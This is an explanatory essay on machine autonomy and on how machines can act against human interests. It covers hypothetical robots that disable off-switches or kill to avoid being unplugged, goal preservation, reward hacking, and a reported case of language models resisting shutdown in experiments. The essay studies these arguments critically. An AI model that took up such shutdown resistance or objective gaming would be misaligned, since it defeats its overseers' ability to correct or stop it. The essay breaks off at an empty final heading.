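Boden did not rate present-day machines, and her axes have no units, so any placement is a rough judgement.

| Machine | Shaped by its own experience | Self-generated mechanisms | Can reflect on and change its mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | None | None |
| Robotaxi | Low | Low to medium | Almost none |
| AI agent | Medium, or higher with a lasting memory | Medium | Some |

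A basic thermostat scores zero on every axis. It responds to the current temperature according to a rule its manufacturer fixed and a setting its owner chose, and it cannot examine either. A thermostat that learns when the household gets up would score slightly higher on the experience axis.

The robotaxi does better. If a cyclist disappears behind a van, the car can allow for her coming out the other side, so it responds to more than its sensors show at that moment. Recorded journeys may also have shaped its software, but most were made by other vehicles. Two cars with the same software will brake in the same way, so neither has much individuality. Training can also produce driving habits that no engineer wrote down, such as edging forward at a junction, which gives the car some claim to self-generated mechanisms. But engineers chose the training data and the objective, and they can remove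 habits they dislike. The car may score hundreds of possible paths before choosing one, but it does not reflect on whether the scoring is right, so a person has to notice if the score undervalues cyclists.

An AI agent also starts out identical to every other copy of its language model. But during a task, everything it has read and done so far affects what it does next. If copies keep notes between tasks, two that work for different people can come to behave differently.

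An LLM agent's tendencies are only partly self-generated. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports how agents behaved with no assigned task. They set up projects for themselves in all six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 models, and turned to philosophical questions in all three runs with Anthropic's Opus models. The paper suggests that training explains this difference between model families. Nine runs are too few to establish much, but the behaviors look more like products of each company's training than choices by individual agents.

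The AI agent's clearest advantage over the car is on the third axis. It can write a plan, find a fault in it and write a better one, and it can revise the notes that will guide it later. But it normally cannot change its *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to anything, including its own notes.

None of the three has what Wheeler requires. An AI agent could write a life-plan in seconds, but it would usually do so because someone had asked for one, and it would move on to the next request just as readily.

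### The objection that people built it

A natural objection to machine autonomy is that people build and program machines, so whatever a machine does is really its makers' doing. Hakli and Mäkelä defend a careful version of this objection in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They argue that even if a robot had every capacity usually thought necessary for moral agency, its history as a product of engineering would undermine its autonomy and responsibility. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) makes the same argument and also considers whether people and robots together could form a group that bears responsibility.

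The argument relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who argues that autonomy depends partly on how an agent came to have its values. Mele imagines a university dean who wants more work out of Beth, an easygoing philosopher. The dean has brainwashers give her the values of her hardest-working colleague while she sleeps. Beth wakes up able to reflect, plan and endorse her new values wholeheartedly, but they do not seem to be her own. If engineers install a robot's values, the robot may be in Beth's position.

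Compatibilists hold that free will is possible even if prior causes determine everything people do. The seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that each person's inner nature settles in advance what that person will do. He still considered people free, because he took freedom to mean acting from that nature without outside constraint. Daniel Dennett made a similar point about the body's cells, writing that "We are each made of mindless robots and nothing else" (quoted in List, 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). On this view, if people can govern themselves despite being made of mechanical parts and formed by their parents, then neither a mechanical make-up nor having been formed by others rules out autonomy in machines. List cites a recent survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers accepted compatibilism.

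The reply defeats the simple objection, but it does not show that any machine is self-governing. In Leibniz's sense, even a wind-up mouse acts from its inner nature when it runs across the floor. The compatibilist still has to say what a person has that the mouse lacks, and whether a machine has it.

It also leaves open whether engineering a machine is more like raising a child or brainwashing Beth. Parents cannot pick a child's values one by one, and the child meets other influences and may reject what she learned at home. Engineers can specify an objective and keep adjusting a machine until it conforms. But the brainwashers overrode values that Beth already had, whereas a new robot has no earlier values to override. Machine learning also gives engineers less precise control than the word "programmed" suggests.

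The makers' continuing power over a machine may matter more to its autonomy than the fact that they made it. Parents gradually lose their power over a child, but a company can retrain its model if it dislikes the model's values. Any changes the model had made to those values would last only as long as the company allowed.

The compatibilist reply does not address a biological version of the objection. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo distinguish systems that constitute their own identity, as all organisms do, from systems whose identity a designer imposes. A living cell continually produces the membrane and molecules that make it a cell. Parents start this process in a child but do not carry it out for her, so pointing to parents does not show that people and machines are alike in this respect. This is a different sense of autonomy, though, since bacteria have it and cannot judge or revise their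 goals.

### Consciousness, reasons and responsibility

A machine might get past these objections and still lack something self-government requires, and the most familiar candidate is consciousness. Prunkl writes that consciousness and self-awareness are normally considered fundamental to autonomy. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) holds that Kant's kind of autonomy requires some form of consciousness but that authenticity does not necessarily require it.

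Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, does not require consciousness even for "strong autonomy", his term for something close to self-government. He argues that people cannot verify whether anyone else is conscious, and that they recognize others as autonomous by how they behave. This explains how people might come to treat an unconscious machine as autonomous, but it doesn't establish that they would be right to do so.

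List gives a better argument for separating autonomy from consciousness, although his subject is free will. He argues that a being could in principle choose between options on the basis of goals, and act on its choices, without having any experiences. It could also have experiences while controlling nothing. But this depends on a minimal notion of choice. If an agent's life-plan has to matter to it, consciousness is harder to leave out.

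Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that autonomy requires relationships that machines cannot enter. She draws on Robert Brandom, for whom making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and the speaker must be ready to justify. She takes from Stephen Darwall the idea that moral obligations arise from demands that people make on one another as equals. She also uses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of *guidance control*, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if it came from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own by accepting responsibility for it.

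These requirements exclude the robotaxi. Its logs may show why it failed to brake, but the car cannot defend the decision or admit that it was wrong. Language models are a harder case because they defend their answers, concede errors and apologize. Battaglia maintains that AI systems do not really make commitments or respond to challenges. This is plausible for a chatbot that forgets each conversation, since a concession it makes today has no effect on what it says tomorrow. The claim is less obvious for an agent that records the concession and acts on it for months.

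Moral responsibility is usually thought to require more than autonomy, so a machine could be self-governing without deserving blame. List, for example, thinks that great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires.

### Do language models qualify?

List sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which means it acts towards goals based on something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. Suppose a coding agent edits a file to fix a bug. The third condition holds if the agent would not have edited the file without that goal, and would still have edited it in slightly different circumstances if it had the same goal.

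List argues that even a computer running a deterministic program may have alternative possibilities, because what is possible depends on the level of description. A description of the system's beliefs and goals leaves out most of the detail of its circuits, so it may be compatible with several next steps even if a complete description of the circuits allows only one. The same is true of people and their brains.

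List decides whether a system meets the conditions by asking what best explains its behaviour. A mechanical explanation of a thermostat is simpler than saying it "believes" the room is too cold, and works just as well, so he denies that the thermostat has free will. He says the same about a chess computer. If a system is so complex that the only practical explanation refers to its goals and choices, he takes this as evidence that it really does choose. He does not claim that current AI systems meet this standard, but he notes that the philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some agents built on language models already have "functional free will".

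Free will in this sense differs from self-government because its three conditions concern how goals lead to choices, not where the goals came from or whether the system can revise them. An AI agent could satisfy all three while pursuing an objective it had no means of questioning.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have even this much. His argument depends on *intentionality*, the way a thought is about something. A person who believes there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about the temperature only to the people who interpret it. Keshet puts language models in the same category. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and then a procedure picks one, often partly at random. Keshet argues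 that this variation is not choice and that the model does not own what it produces. It may produce a statement that people ought to keep their promises and later a justification for breaking one, and Keshet holds that it cannot reconcile the two.

Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but other parts of his argument are weaker. He says that models learn by predicting the next token in existing text, and that sampling happens only after training. But companies also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well. Someone else still decides what scores well, so this does not make the model's goals its own, but it does mean that the statistics of human text are not the only influence on its behaviour. People contradict themselves about promises too, and a model can often reconcile two statements when someone points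 out the conflict.

Describing the mechanism does not settle the matter either, since one could equally describe a person as a network of firing neurons. List cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs about the world might help a model predict text, so whether it has them is largely an empirical question. He also cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encoded places and dates. Keshet replies to such arguments that internal states can play the right role in a system without meaning anything to the system itself. It is hard to see what experiment could test whether they mean anything to it.

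Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose a standard that is easier to check. An agent's actions and goals must reflect what it has learned and experienced as an individual, and it must be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone, and may then start trying to crack open everything it finds. They concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents in this sense. They saw the most promise in a simulated town whose characters, each run by a language model, remembered events and made plans based on them. They thought these characters could arguably be called genuine agents within the simulation, although the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or invented events.

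AI agents now work alone for much longer than they did in 2024, but that doesn't make them more autonomous by this standard. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that chatbots already change through their interactions with people, and that developers monitor these changes closely to prevent racist, biased or false output. People therefore still decide what a chatbot should learn and how. Relaxing this supervision might bring a model closer to self-government, but its developer would be less sure what values it ended up with.

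## Can a machine act against human interests without a will of its own?

In the broad sense, a machine acts against human interests whenever its actions leave people worse off. It can do this without choosing its own goals. The robotaxi does not choose its own goals, and neither does any other machine described so far. Wheeler starts his discussion of superintelligence from the intuition that the threat arises only once a machine is a fully autonomous agent. This is plausible for a machine that rebels, but a machine can leave people worse off without rebelling, in at least four ways.

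### Four kinds of harm

A machine causes *harm by failure* when it misperceives or malfunctions and someone gets hurt. For example, a robotaxi mistakes a cyclist for a shadow and hits her. This only requires that the machine can do damage and that nobody is able to correct the mistake in time. Even a thermostat can cause such harm if its sensor breaks and it overheats a baby's room.

*Harm by wrong objective* occurs when a machine works as specified, but its objective leaves out or undervalues someone's interests. For example, a company might reward its robotaxis for quick pick-ups, which leads them to block cycle lanes. The machine must choose between actions according to some score, but it needs no information about the people it harms.

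In *harm foreseen and accepted*, the machine predicts the harm and acts anyway because doing so better serves its goal. This requires a model of the world that can predict how an action will affect people and a way to weigh those effects against the goal. A robotaxi would cause this kind of harm if it blocked a lane after predicting that this would force a cyclist to swerve into traffic.

*Harm sought* is harm that is itself the machine's goal. To seek harm, a machine must be able to pick out a victim and work towards hurting them.

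Most of these harms do not require self-government. A machine with no goals can cause harm because of a broken sensor. A machine with a wrong objective has a goal, but its designers supplied it, and a machine that could question the goal might even avoid the harm. A machine can foresee and accept a harm by making a prediction and comparing two quantities on a scale that someone else gave it. Harm that a machine seeks is harder to judge, because wanting to hurt someone seems to require a will.

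### A car that weighs the risk

Suppose a self-driving car detects an object ahead and has to decide whether to brake. Its software estimates the probability *p* that the object is a person. Its designers have set two costs, *H* for hitting a person and *F* for stopping needlessly. If the car drives on, its expected cost is *p* × *H*. If it brakes, it avoids hitting anyone but may have stopped for nothing, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. It should therefore brake when

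*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*H* + *F*). The fraction on the right is the car's braking threshold. The table compares two cars that both put the probability at 5%.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of hitting a person (*H*) | 1000 | 50 |
| Cost of a needless stop (*F*) | 1 | 5 |
| Braking threshold | About 0.1% | About 9% |
| Expected cost of driving on at 5% | 50 | 2.5 |
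| Expected cost of braking at 5% | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| Decision | Brakes | Drives on |

The two cars have the same sensors, make the same estimate and act without human input, so they are equally independent and could have the same SAE level. The only difference is that Car A treats hitting a person as 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, while Car B treats it as ten times as bad. If Car B's estimates are accurate, about one in twenty of the objects it drives at with this degree of doubt will be a person.

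Designers have reason to worry about needless stops. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh describes getting stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms, which is partly why the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, could not make an emergency stop by itself.

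The formula can produce all four kinds of harm. Suppose Car A's camera fails to pick out a woman in a dark coat, and its software puts *p* at 0.01%. The car will hit her despite its cautious values for *H* and *F*. This is harm by failure, with the error in *p*. Car B does harm by wrong objective, because its values for *H* and *F* are wrong. The kinds of harm can overlap, since Car B also accepts a foreseen risk when it calculates a 5% chance of hitting someone and drives on. Car A accepts risks too, if they are below 0.1%. Any usable car must accept some risk, because one with a threshold of zero would stop whenever it calculated any chance of hitting someone.

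Finally, suppose someone sets *H* to −50, so that hitting a person counts as a gain. Then *p* × *H* can never exceed (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the car never brakes for anyone. If the same values governed its steering, it would steer toward people. The car does not set *H* or *F* itself in any of these cases.

### The purpose put into the machine

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines with the wrong objective. He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always control what they build. His counterexample was checkers programs that learned from the record of their earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it.

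Wiener imagined two machines that could harm people while pursuing only the purpose people gave them. The first is a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity. The factory might bankrupt its owner by filling his warehouse with bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The second machine learns to fight a push-button war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

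He advised people to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want when they cannot stop the machine in time, because it acts too fast or because nobody can undo what it has done. An owner who walked around the bottle factory every morning would see the stock piling up and switch the machines off. Operational independence therefore makes a wrong objective more dangerous, even though the machine has no self-government.

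Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a widely used AI textbook, has developed Wiener's warning. In the slides for his talk *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), he paired it with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got what he asked for. *If We Succeed* (2022) describes what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works for Go, where the objective is to win, but he argues that in the real world people have very little chance of writing down everything they care about. In his view, a highly competent machine with an incomplete objective is enough to cause a catastrophe, and there is "no need to posit some form of emergent consciousness" that produces goals of its own.

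Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explained that if an objective depends on only some of the things a machine can affect, the machine will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a robotaxi's objective covers journey time and fuel, but not how much room the car leaves when it passes a cyclist. If passing closer saves half a second, the car does better on its objective by passing closer, and nothing in the objective sets a minimum gap. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that such extremes are likely if the machine drives its objective to values that would not arise naturally, but might not be if it only has to reach a plausible value.

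A machine can also satisfy its objective without doing its job. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for seeing as few tomatoes in need of water as possible. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

Some objectives do not distinguish helping people from manipulating them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a video service whose algorithm scores 1 if the user watches and 0 if she doesn't. She will watch whichever of comedy or drama she prefers, but she will also watch anything addictive. The algorithm can therefore get a perfect score either by learning her taste or by showing her addictive videos. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell claims that real social media algorithms that maximize clicks go further and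 learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict. He says more cautiously that this may be contributing to polarization and extremism.

### What a machine foresees and what it intends

Criminal law has categories that resemble these kinds of harm, and *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) applies them to machines that learn. A person has *direct intent* if they aim for the result. They have *oblique intent* if the result is a side effect they know is virtually certain, such as the deaths of the passengers when someone blows up a plane to collect the insurance. A person who consciously takes an unreasonable risk is *reckless*. Car B, which drives on at a risk of 5%, comes closest to recklessness. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to do criminal harm as a side effect than as an aim, because they focus on a single outcome and lack common sense.

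Not every algorithm can foresee side effects. Some game-playing programs use *model-free reinforcement learning*, which means they learn which actions score well in which situations without predicting what those actions will lead to. Suppose a delivery robot trained this way keeps knocking people over because its objective rewards only speed. This is harm by wrong objective, however often it happens. If engineers then enabled the robot to predict that people would fall but left its objective unchanged, the same behaviour would become harm foreseen and accepted, even though the robot would have no more control over its objective than before.

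Ward and colleagues propose a way to tell an intended effect from a side effect. Suppose an agent chose one action over another. The agent intended an outcome of the chosen action if the rejected action would have been just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would not burn the garage, so he intended to get the money. He would still burn it if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

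By this test, Car B does not intend to hit anyone, because a guarantee that it would hit the person even if it braked would not make braking more attractive. The car with *H* set to −50 does intend the harm, although someone else chose the number. If it is certain that the object is a person, a collision is all it gains by driving on, so braking would be just as good if it also guaranteed a collision. Ward and colleagues' test does not depend on whether an agent is conscious or where its goals came from.

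### Omohundro's chess robot

A machine may also come to intend harm that nobody wrote into its objective. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot in *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). Speaking after an expert on the ethics of military robots, he told the audience that even chess robots could be harmful.

Omohundro sets out the reasoning in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), using a robot whose objective rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. When asked whether a robot is safe, roboticists often answer that they can always unplug it, but an unplugged robot wins no games. If the robot can predict this, it will adopt the subgoal of preventing anyone from unplugging it. If it also predicts that the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to kill him, because nothing in its objective gives a negative weight to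 murder. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows the argument easily.

Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and describes several others. The robot has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors. It would also resist being made to play checkers, because it would then play less chess. He does not think this behaviour is inevitable, since a drive operates only if nothing counteracts it. He recommends giving machines cooperative goals and backing these with laws and enforcement.

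Russell makes the same argument about a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it must disable its off-switch. Under Ward and colleagues' test, this resistance to being switched off is intended, because the robot could skip disabling the switch if it were sure to stay on anyway.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalizes the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Surviving helps a machine achieve many different goals, so it can have a reason to survive even if survival is not one of its final goals. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that may be hard to resist. For example, we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, though most have good reason to do so.

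### "Who put the knife in the hand of the robot?"

Johnson and Verdicchio object that Omohundro takes a metaphor literally. They argue that "goal", "drive" and "self-protection" do not mean the same thing for a robot as for a person. They also think the metaphor distracts from the fact that people built the robot. They ask "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" because, to stab someone, it would need an arm that can hold a knife, sensors that can locate the victim, and software that connects the two.

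The argument holds despite the objection to its wording, because it can be restated without the disputed words. The robot's software generates possible sequences of actions, predicts how many games each would win, and carries out the one with the highest prediction. Sequences in which someone soon switches the robot off score badly. If the software finds a sequence in which nobody can switch it off, it will select that one. Goal-directed behaviour is enough to produce this result, without any fear of death or urge to survive.

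An ordinary chess program considers only chess moves. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project, argues that such a program's goal has no meaning outside its *search space*, the set of possibilities its designers allow it to consider. More computing power would only make it better at chess. But the post concedes that a program with a wider search space could find the tactics Omohundro describes. A military drone that can identify and kill combatants, for example, might kill its opponent if people taught it chess.

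The argument therefore applies only to machines that can predict the effects of being switched off and act to prevent it. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that people decide whether to build such machines, and asking who supplied the knife helps to decide who is to blame, but it does not make the robot less dangerous. An AI agent that can write code, send emails and spend money can choose from a very wide range of actions, and nobody has to add each harmful option separately. Some language models have already resisted shutdown in experiments.

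Thorstad challenges a different step in the argument, the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he applies this reasoning to self-preservation. A machine with several goals might accept being switched off, so the argument needs further assumptions about what its goals are and how much each one counts.

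This is a fair criticism. The chess robot is dangerous partly because Omohundro gives it only one goal. But adding a penalty for harming people is not enough if the penalty is too small. Car B's designers included a penalty for hitting a person, and the car still drives on at 5%.

Thorstad also doubts that advanced machines would take their instructions so literally. Russell once imagined people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours so that it could test millions of drugs. Thorstad put the scenario to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and said that its aim would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. This shows that the model could recognize the right answer when asked, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do while pursuing a goal over many steps.

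Russell proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its owner would welcome its plan, making it worth 10 points to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, making it worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and lets her switch it off when she dislikes the plan, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the off-switch alone, provided its owner knows what she wants and acts on it. If the robot were certain of its objective, it would gain nothing by waiting.

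### Does seeking harm require a will?

A machine can pursue harm without a will of its own, because people can give it the goal of hurting someone. An autonomous weapon attacks its targets because its makers designed it to, and it did not choose that purpose any more than a thermostat chooses its temperature setting.

The chess robot is a borderline case between accepting harm and seeking it. It aims to stop the roboticist, but only so that it can play more chess. If locking a door would protect its power supply just as well, it would have no reason to hurt him.

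A machine might also acquire a harmful final goal by accident during training. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent came to treat collecting keys as a goal as well, and where keys were plentiful, it ignored the chests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that people want to shut down, but that learns to treat each step towards shutdown as rewarding in itself. It may then stay on indefinitely to keep collecting that reward.

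In the same way, a guard robot that learned to tackle burglars in order to protect a house might start to treat tackling people as a goal in itself. Neither the robot nor its designers would have chosen that goal. This example is hypothetical, and Thorstad notes that many known cases involve very simple systems. He expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems become more capable and train in more varied situations.

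A machine needs self-government only for a narrower kind of harm, in which it examines its goals and decides for itself that hurting people should be one of them. The victim might not be able to tell this machine from a weapon or a badly trained guard robot. But a machine that could choose such a goal could also reject it, even if its designers gave it that goal.

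## Would a machine that chose its own goals respect people?

A machine that could reject a harmful goal could also reject a good one. Hooker and Kim argue in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019) that such a machine would have to treat people ethically. Bostrom, Omohundro and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky hold that a rational machine would keep whatever final goal it started with, good or bad. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig replies in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a machine with a broad understanding of the world might well revise its goal.

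### Why a truly autonomous machine might have to be ethical

Hooker and Kim object to treating autonomy as mere independence. They imagine a child who says that 2 + 2 = 5 and insists that this is his autonomous choice. In their view he has misunderstood autonomy, because an autonomous choice needs a rational basis. A student who declares it ethical to harm the innocent makes the same mistake. Independence without a rational basis can be dangerous. For example, a caregiver robot that finds its own ways of making dinner might put its owner's cat in the microwave.

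They also distinguish actions from mere behaviour. A mosquito's bite has only a causal explanation, in chemistry and biology, and so does a hiccup. When someone holds her breath to stop the hiccups, there is a causal explanation in her brain, but she also has reasons, because hiccups are annoying and people say that holding your breath cures them. Her reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain what she did.

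Their argument runs as follows:

1. Behaviour counts as autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Therefore, unethical behaviour is never autonomous action.

The third premise, the surprising one, relies on the idea that the force of a reason does not depend on who has it. If someone thinks her reasons justify an action, she must accept that they would justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. This leads to the *generalization principle*, under which an agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way.

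The principle works like Kant's test for false promises. A machine that lies for convenience fails it, because such lies would deceive nobody if everyone told them. But some lies pass. Workers in the Amsterdam building where Anne Frank's family was hiding told the police that they did not know where the family was. They lied to avoid tipping off the police, and the lie would still serve that purpose if everyone with the same reason lied, even if the police believed none of them.

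A designer might program a self-driving ambulance to use its siren and lights for non-emergency patients, because this gets them there faster. This would fail the principle, because if all ambulances did it, other drivers would ignore sirens and the siren would no longer save time. To get around this, the designer could write a separate instruction for each route and hour, such as one for trips between two particular addresses from 9 to 10 a.m. Each instruction would apply so rarely that drivers would not change their habits, so each would pass the test. Hooker and Kim answer that the test must apply to the real reason for using the siren, which is to save time on every such trip.

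They derive a second principle, *respecting autonomy*, which forbids an agent from adopting a plan that it is rationally bound to believe will interfere with another agent's plan. If a machine overrides someone's plan for certain reasons, that person could conceivably have the same reasons to override the machine's. Since reasons apply to everyone, the machine would be endorsing interference with its own plans, which amounts to deciding not to do what it has decided to do.

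This principle allows some force. A pedestrian who steps into the road to catch a bus plans to cross only if no car is coming, so a robot that pulls her out of the path of a car she hasn't seen does not interfere with her plan. The principle also does not protect unethical plans. A robot may grab a thief's arm, but it may not lock someone in a closet to stop him from cheating on his taxes, because that would also prevent him from doing many ethical things.

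A machine that followed these principles would respect people without always obeying them. People would also have to follow the principles in how they treat the machine. Switching it off in the middle of an ethical plan might wrong it, unless it had consented to that possibility.

### Could an egoist be coherent?

An egoist cares only about his own interests. If he can be perfectly coherent, so can a ruthless machine, and the third premise is false.

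The generalization principle rules out egoists who rely on other people's trust, such as one who makes false promises. But an egoist who does not need anyone's trust can satisfy the principle. Suppose a robotaxi drives past an injured cyclist to save time. The robotaxi would still save time if every car did the same. A machine strong enough to take what it wants by force would not need trust either.

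The principle of respecting autonomy is a bigger obstacle, since taking things by force interferes with their owners' plans, but the argument for it is open to doubt. Two chess players can each try to win while accepting that the other has just as good a reason to try. Neither contradicts herself, because accepting that her opponent has a reason to win does not mean deciding to lose. An egoist can view life in general the same way, accepting that everyone has reason to put themselves first while still intending to come out ahead. Hooker and Kim could reply that chess players consent to the contest and the egoist's victims do not. That is a good reason to condemn him, but it does not show that his reasoning is incoherent.

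The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued similarly in 1978 that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tries to rebut this and other claims that intelligent beings are bound to behave morally. He points out that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block detonation because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

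### If a machine fails the test

Even if coherence does exclude egoists, a machine that fails the test is no less dangerous. It could kill people for the metal in their cars, and by Hooker and Kim's definition it would not be acting autonomously, any more than a mosquito is.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, makes the same point about the strong form of *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. A machine could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paper clips. Internalism allows this and implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung remarks "is not comforting." Bostrom similarly warns that a system can fall short of a philosopher's standard of rationality and still be very powerful.

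Hooker and Kim accept part of this. They regard machines that are merely independent as a threat, and they do not claim that anyone can or should build truly autonomous ones. If people do move in this direction, they advise building machines that can give a coherent reason for everything they do. Such a machine would need to run thought experiments, such as working out whether drivers would ignore ambulances if every ambulance abused its siren, but it would not need feelings or sympathy. The output of a neural network would not be enough, because on their account it causes the machine's behaviour but is not a reason for it. They call the task "extremely daunting" and think people may manage it only in limited areas such as driving or household chores.

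Engineers would also have to check that the reasons a machine gives are the ones that produce its behaviour. The ambulance could give an acceptable reason for every trip while acting on an unacceptable one.

### The finality argument

Hooker and Kim's machine has to justify its plans to itself. On another view of rationality, a machine judges its plans by its final goal and has nothing by which to judge the goal. Totschnig calls the resulting argument the *finality argument*, and finds versions of it in the work of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro:

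1. A rational agent judges every possible action by how well it serves the agent's current final goal.
2. Changing that goal is one of the possible actions.
3. An agent that changes its final goal will usually stop working towards the old one, which makes the old one less likely to be achieved.
4. Therefore, a rational agent will usually keep its final goal.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a machine whose final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is the number of paper clips. If it expects to make a billion by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal. It can still change its methods,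 for example by using aluminium wire instead of steel, because they are only means to that goal.

Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity". For software, he considers it in a sense even more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself may lose nothing when one copy stops running, as long as the other copies have the same goal.

The conclusion includes "usually" because there are exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it enough to make deals. Or it might start with a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Häggström adds a case of blackmail, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paper clip it finds unless the paper clip machine switches its goal to preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paper clips in return. The paper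 clip machine agrees because this leads to the most paper clips.

People seem to be counterexamples to the argument, since a political campaigner may give up her cause and devote herself to her family. According to Totschnig, defenders of the argument reply that evolution left people with a jumble of competing motives and no real final goal, whereas engineers can give a machine a clear one. A machine with an explicit numerical objective does have a clear goal, but it is less obvious that a language model does, because its tendencies come from training on many kinds of text and tasks.

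### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. She never neglects a goal while she has it. Giving up a goal is therefore not irrational, although keeping it may be rational.

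A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and pressing the button is necessary to get one.

Other comments in the discussion suggest that the answer depends on how a machine scores the future. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the states of the world at successive times. Let *V*₀ be the score that the machine's present goal gives to a state, and let *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on be the scores given by whatever goal it has at each later time. One machine might maximize

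*V*₀(*s*₁) + *V*₀(*s*₂) + *V*₀(*s*₃) + …

This machine judges the whole future by its present goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. Another might maximize

*V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + *V*₃(*s*₃) + …

One kind of machine that chooses its own goals scores each moment by the goal it will have then. It has no reason to protect its present goal, but it has a reason to replace it with one that is very easy to achieve. A machine of this kind built to make paper clips might give itself the goal of doing nothing and get a perfect score forever.

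The finality argument works for the first machine but not the second. Rationality alone does not determine which kind people will build, though the first is more useful to its owner because the second would soon stop working.

### Fear and hope

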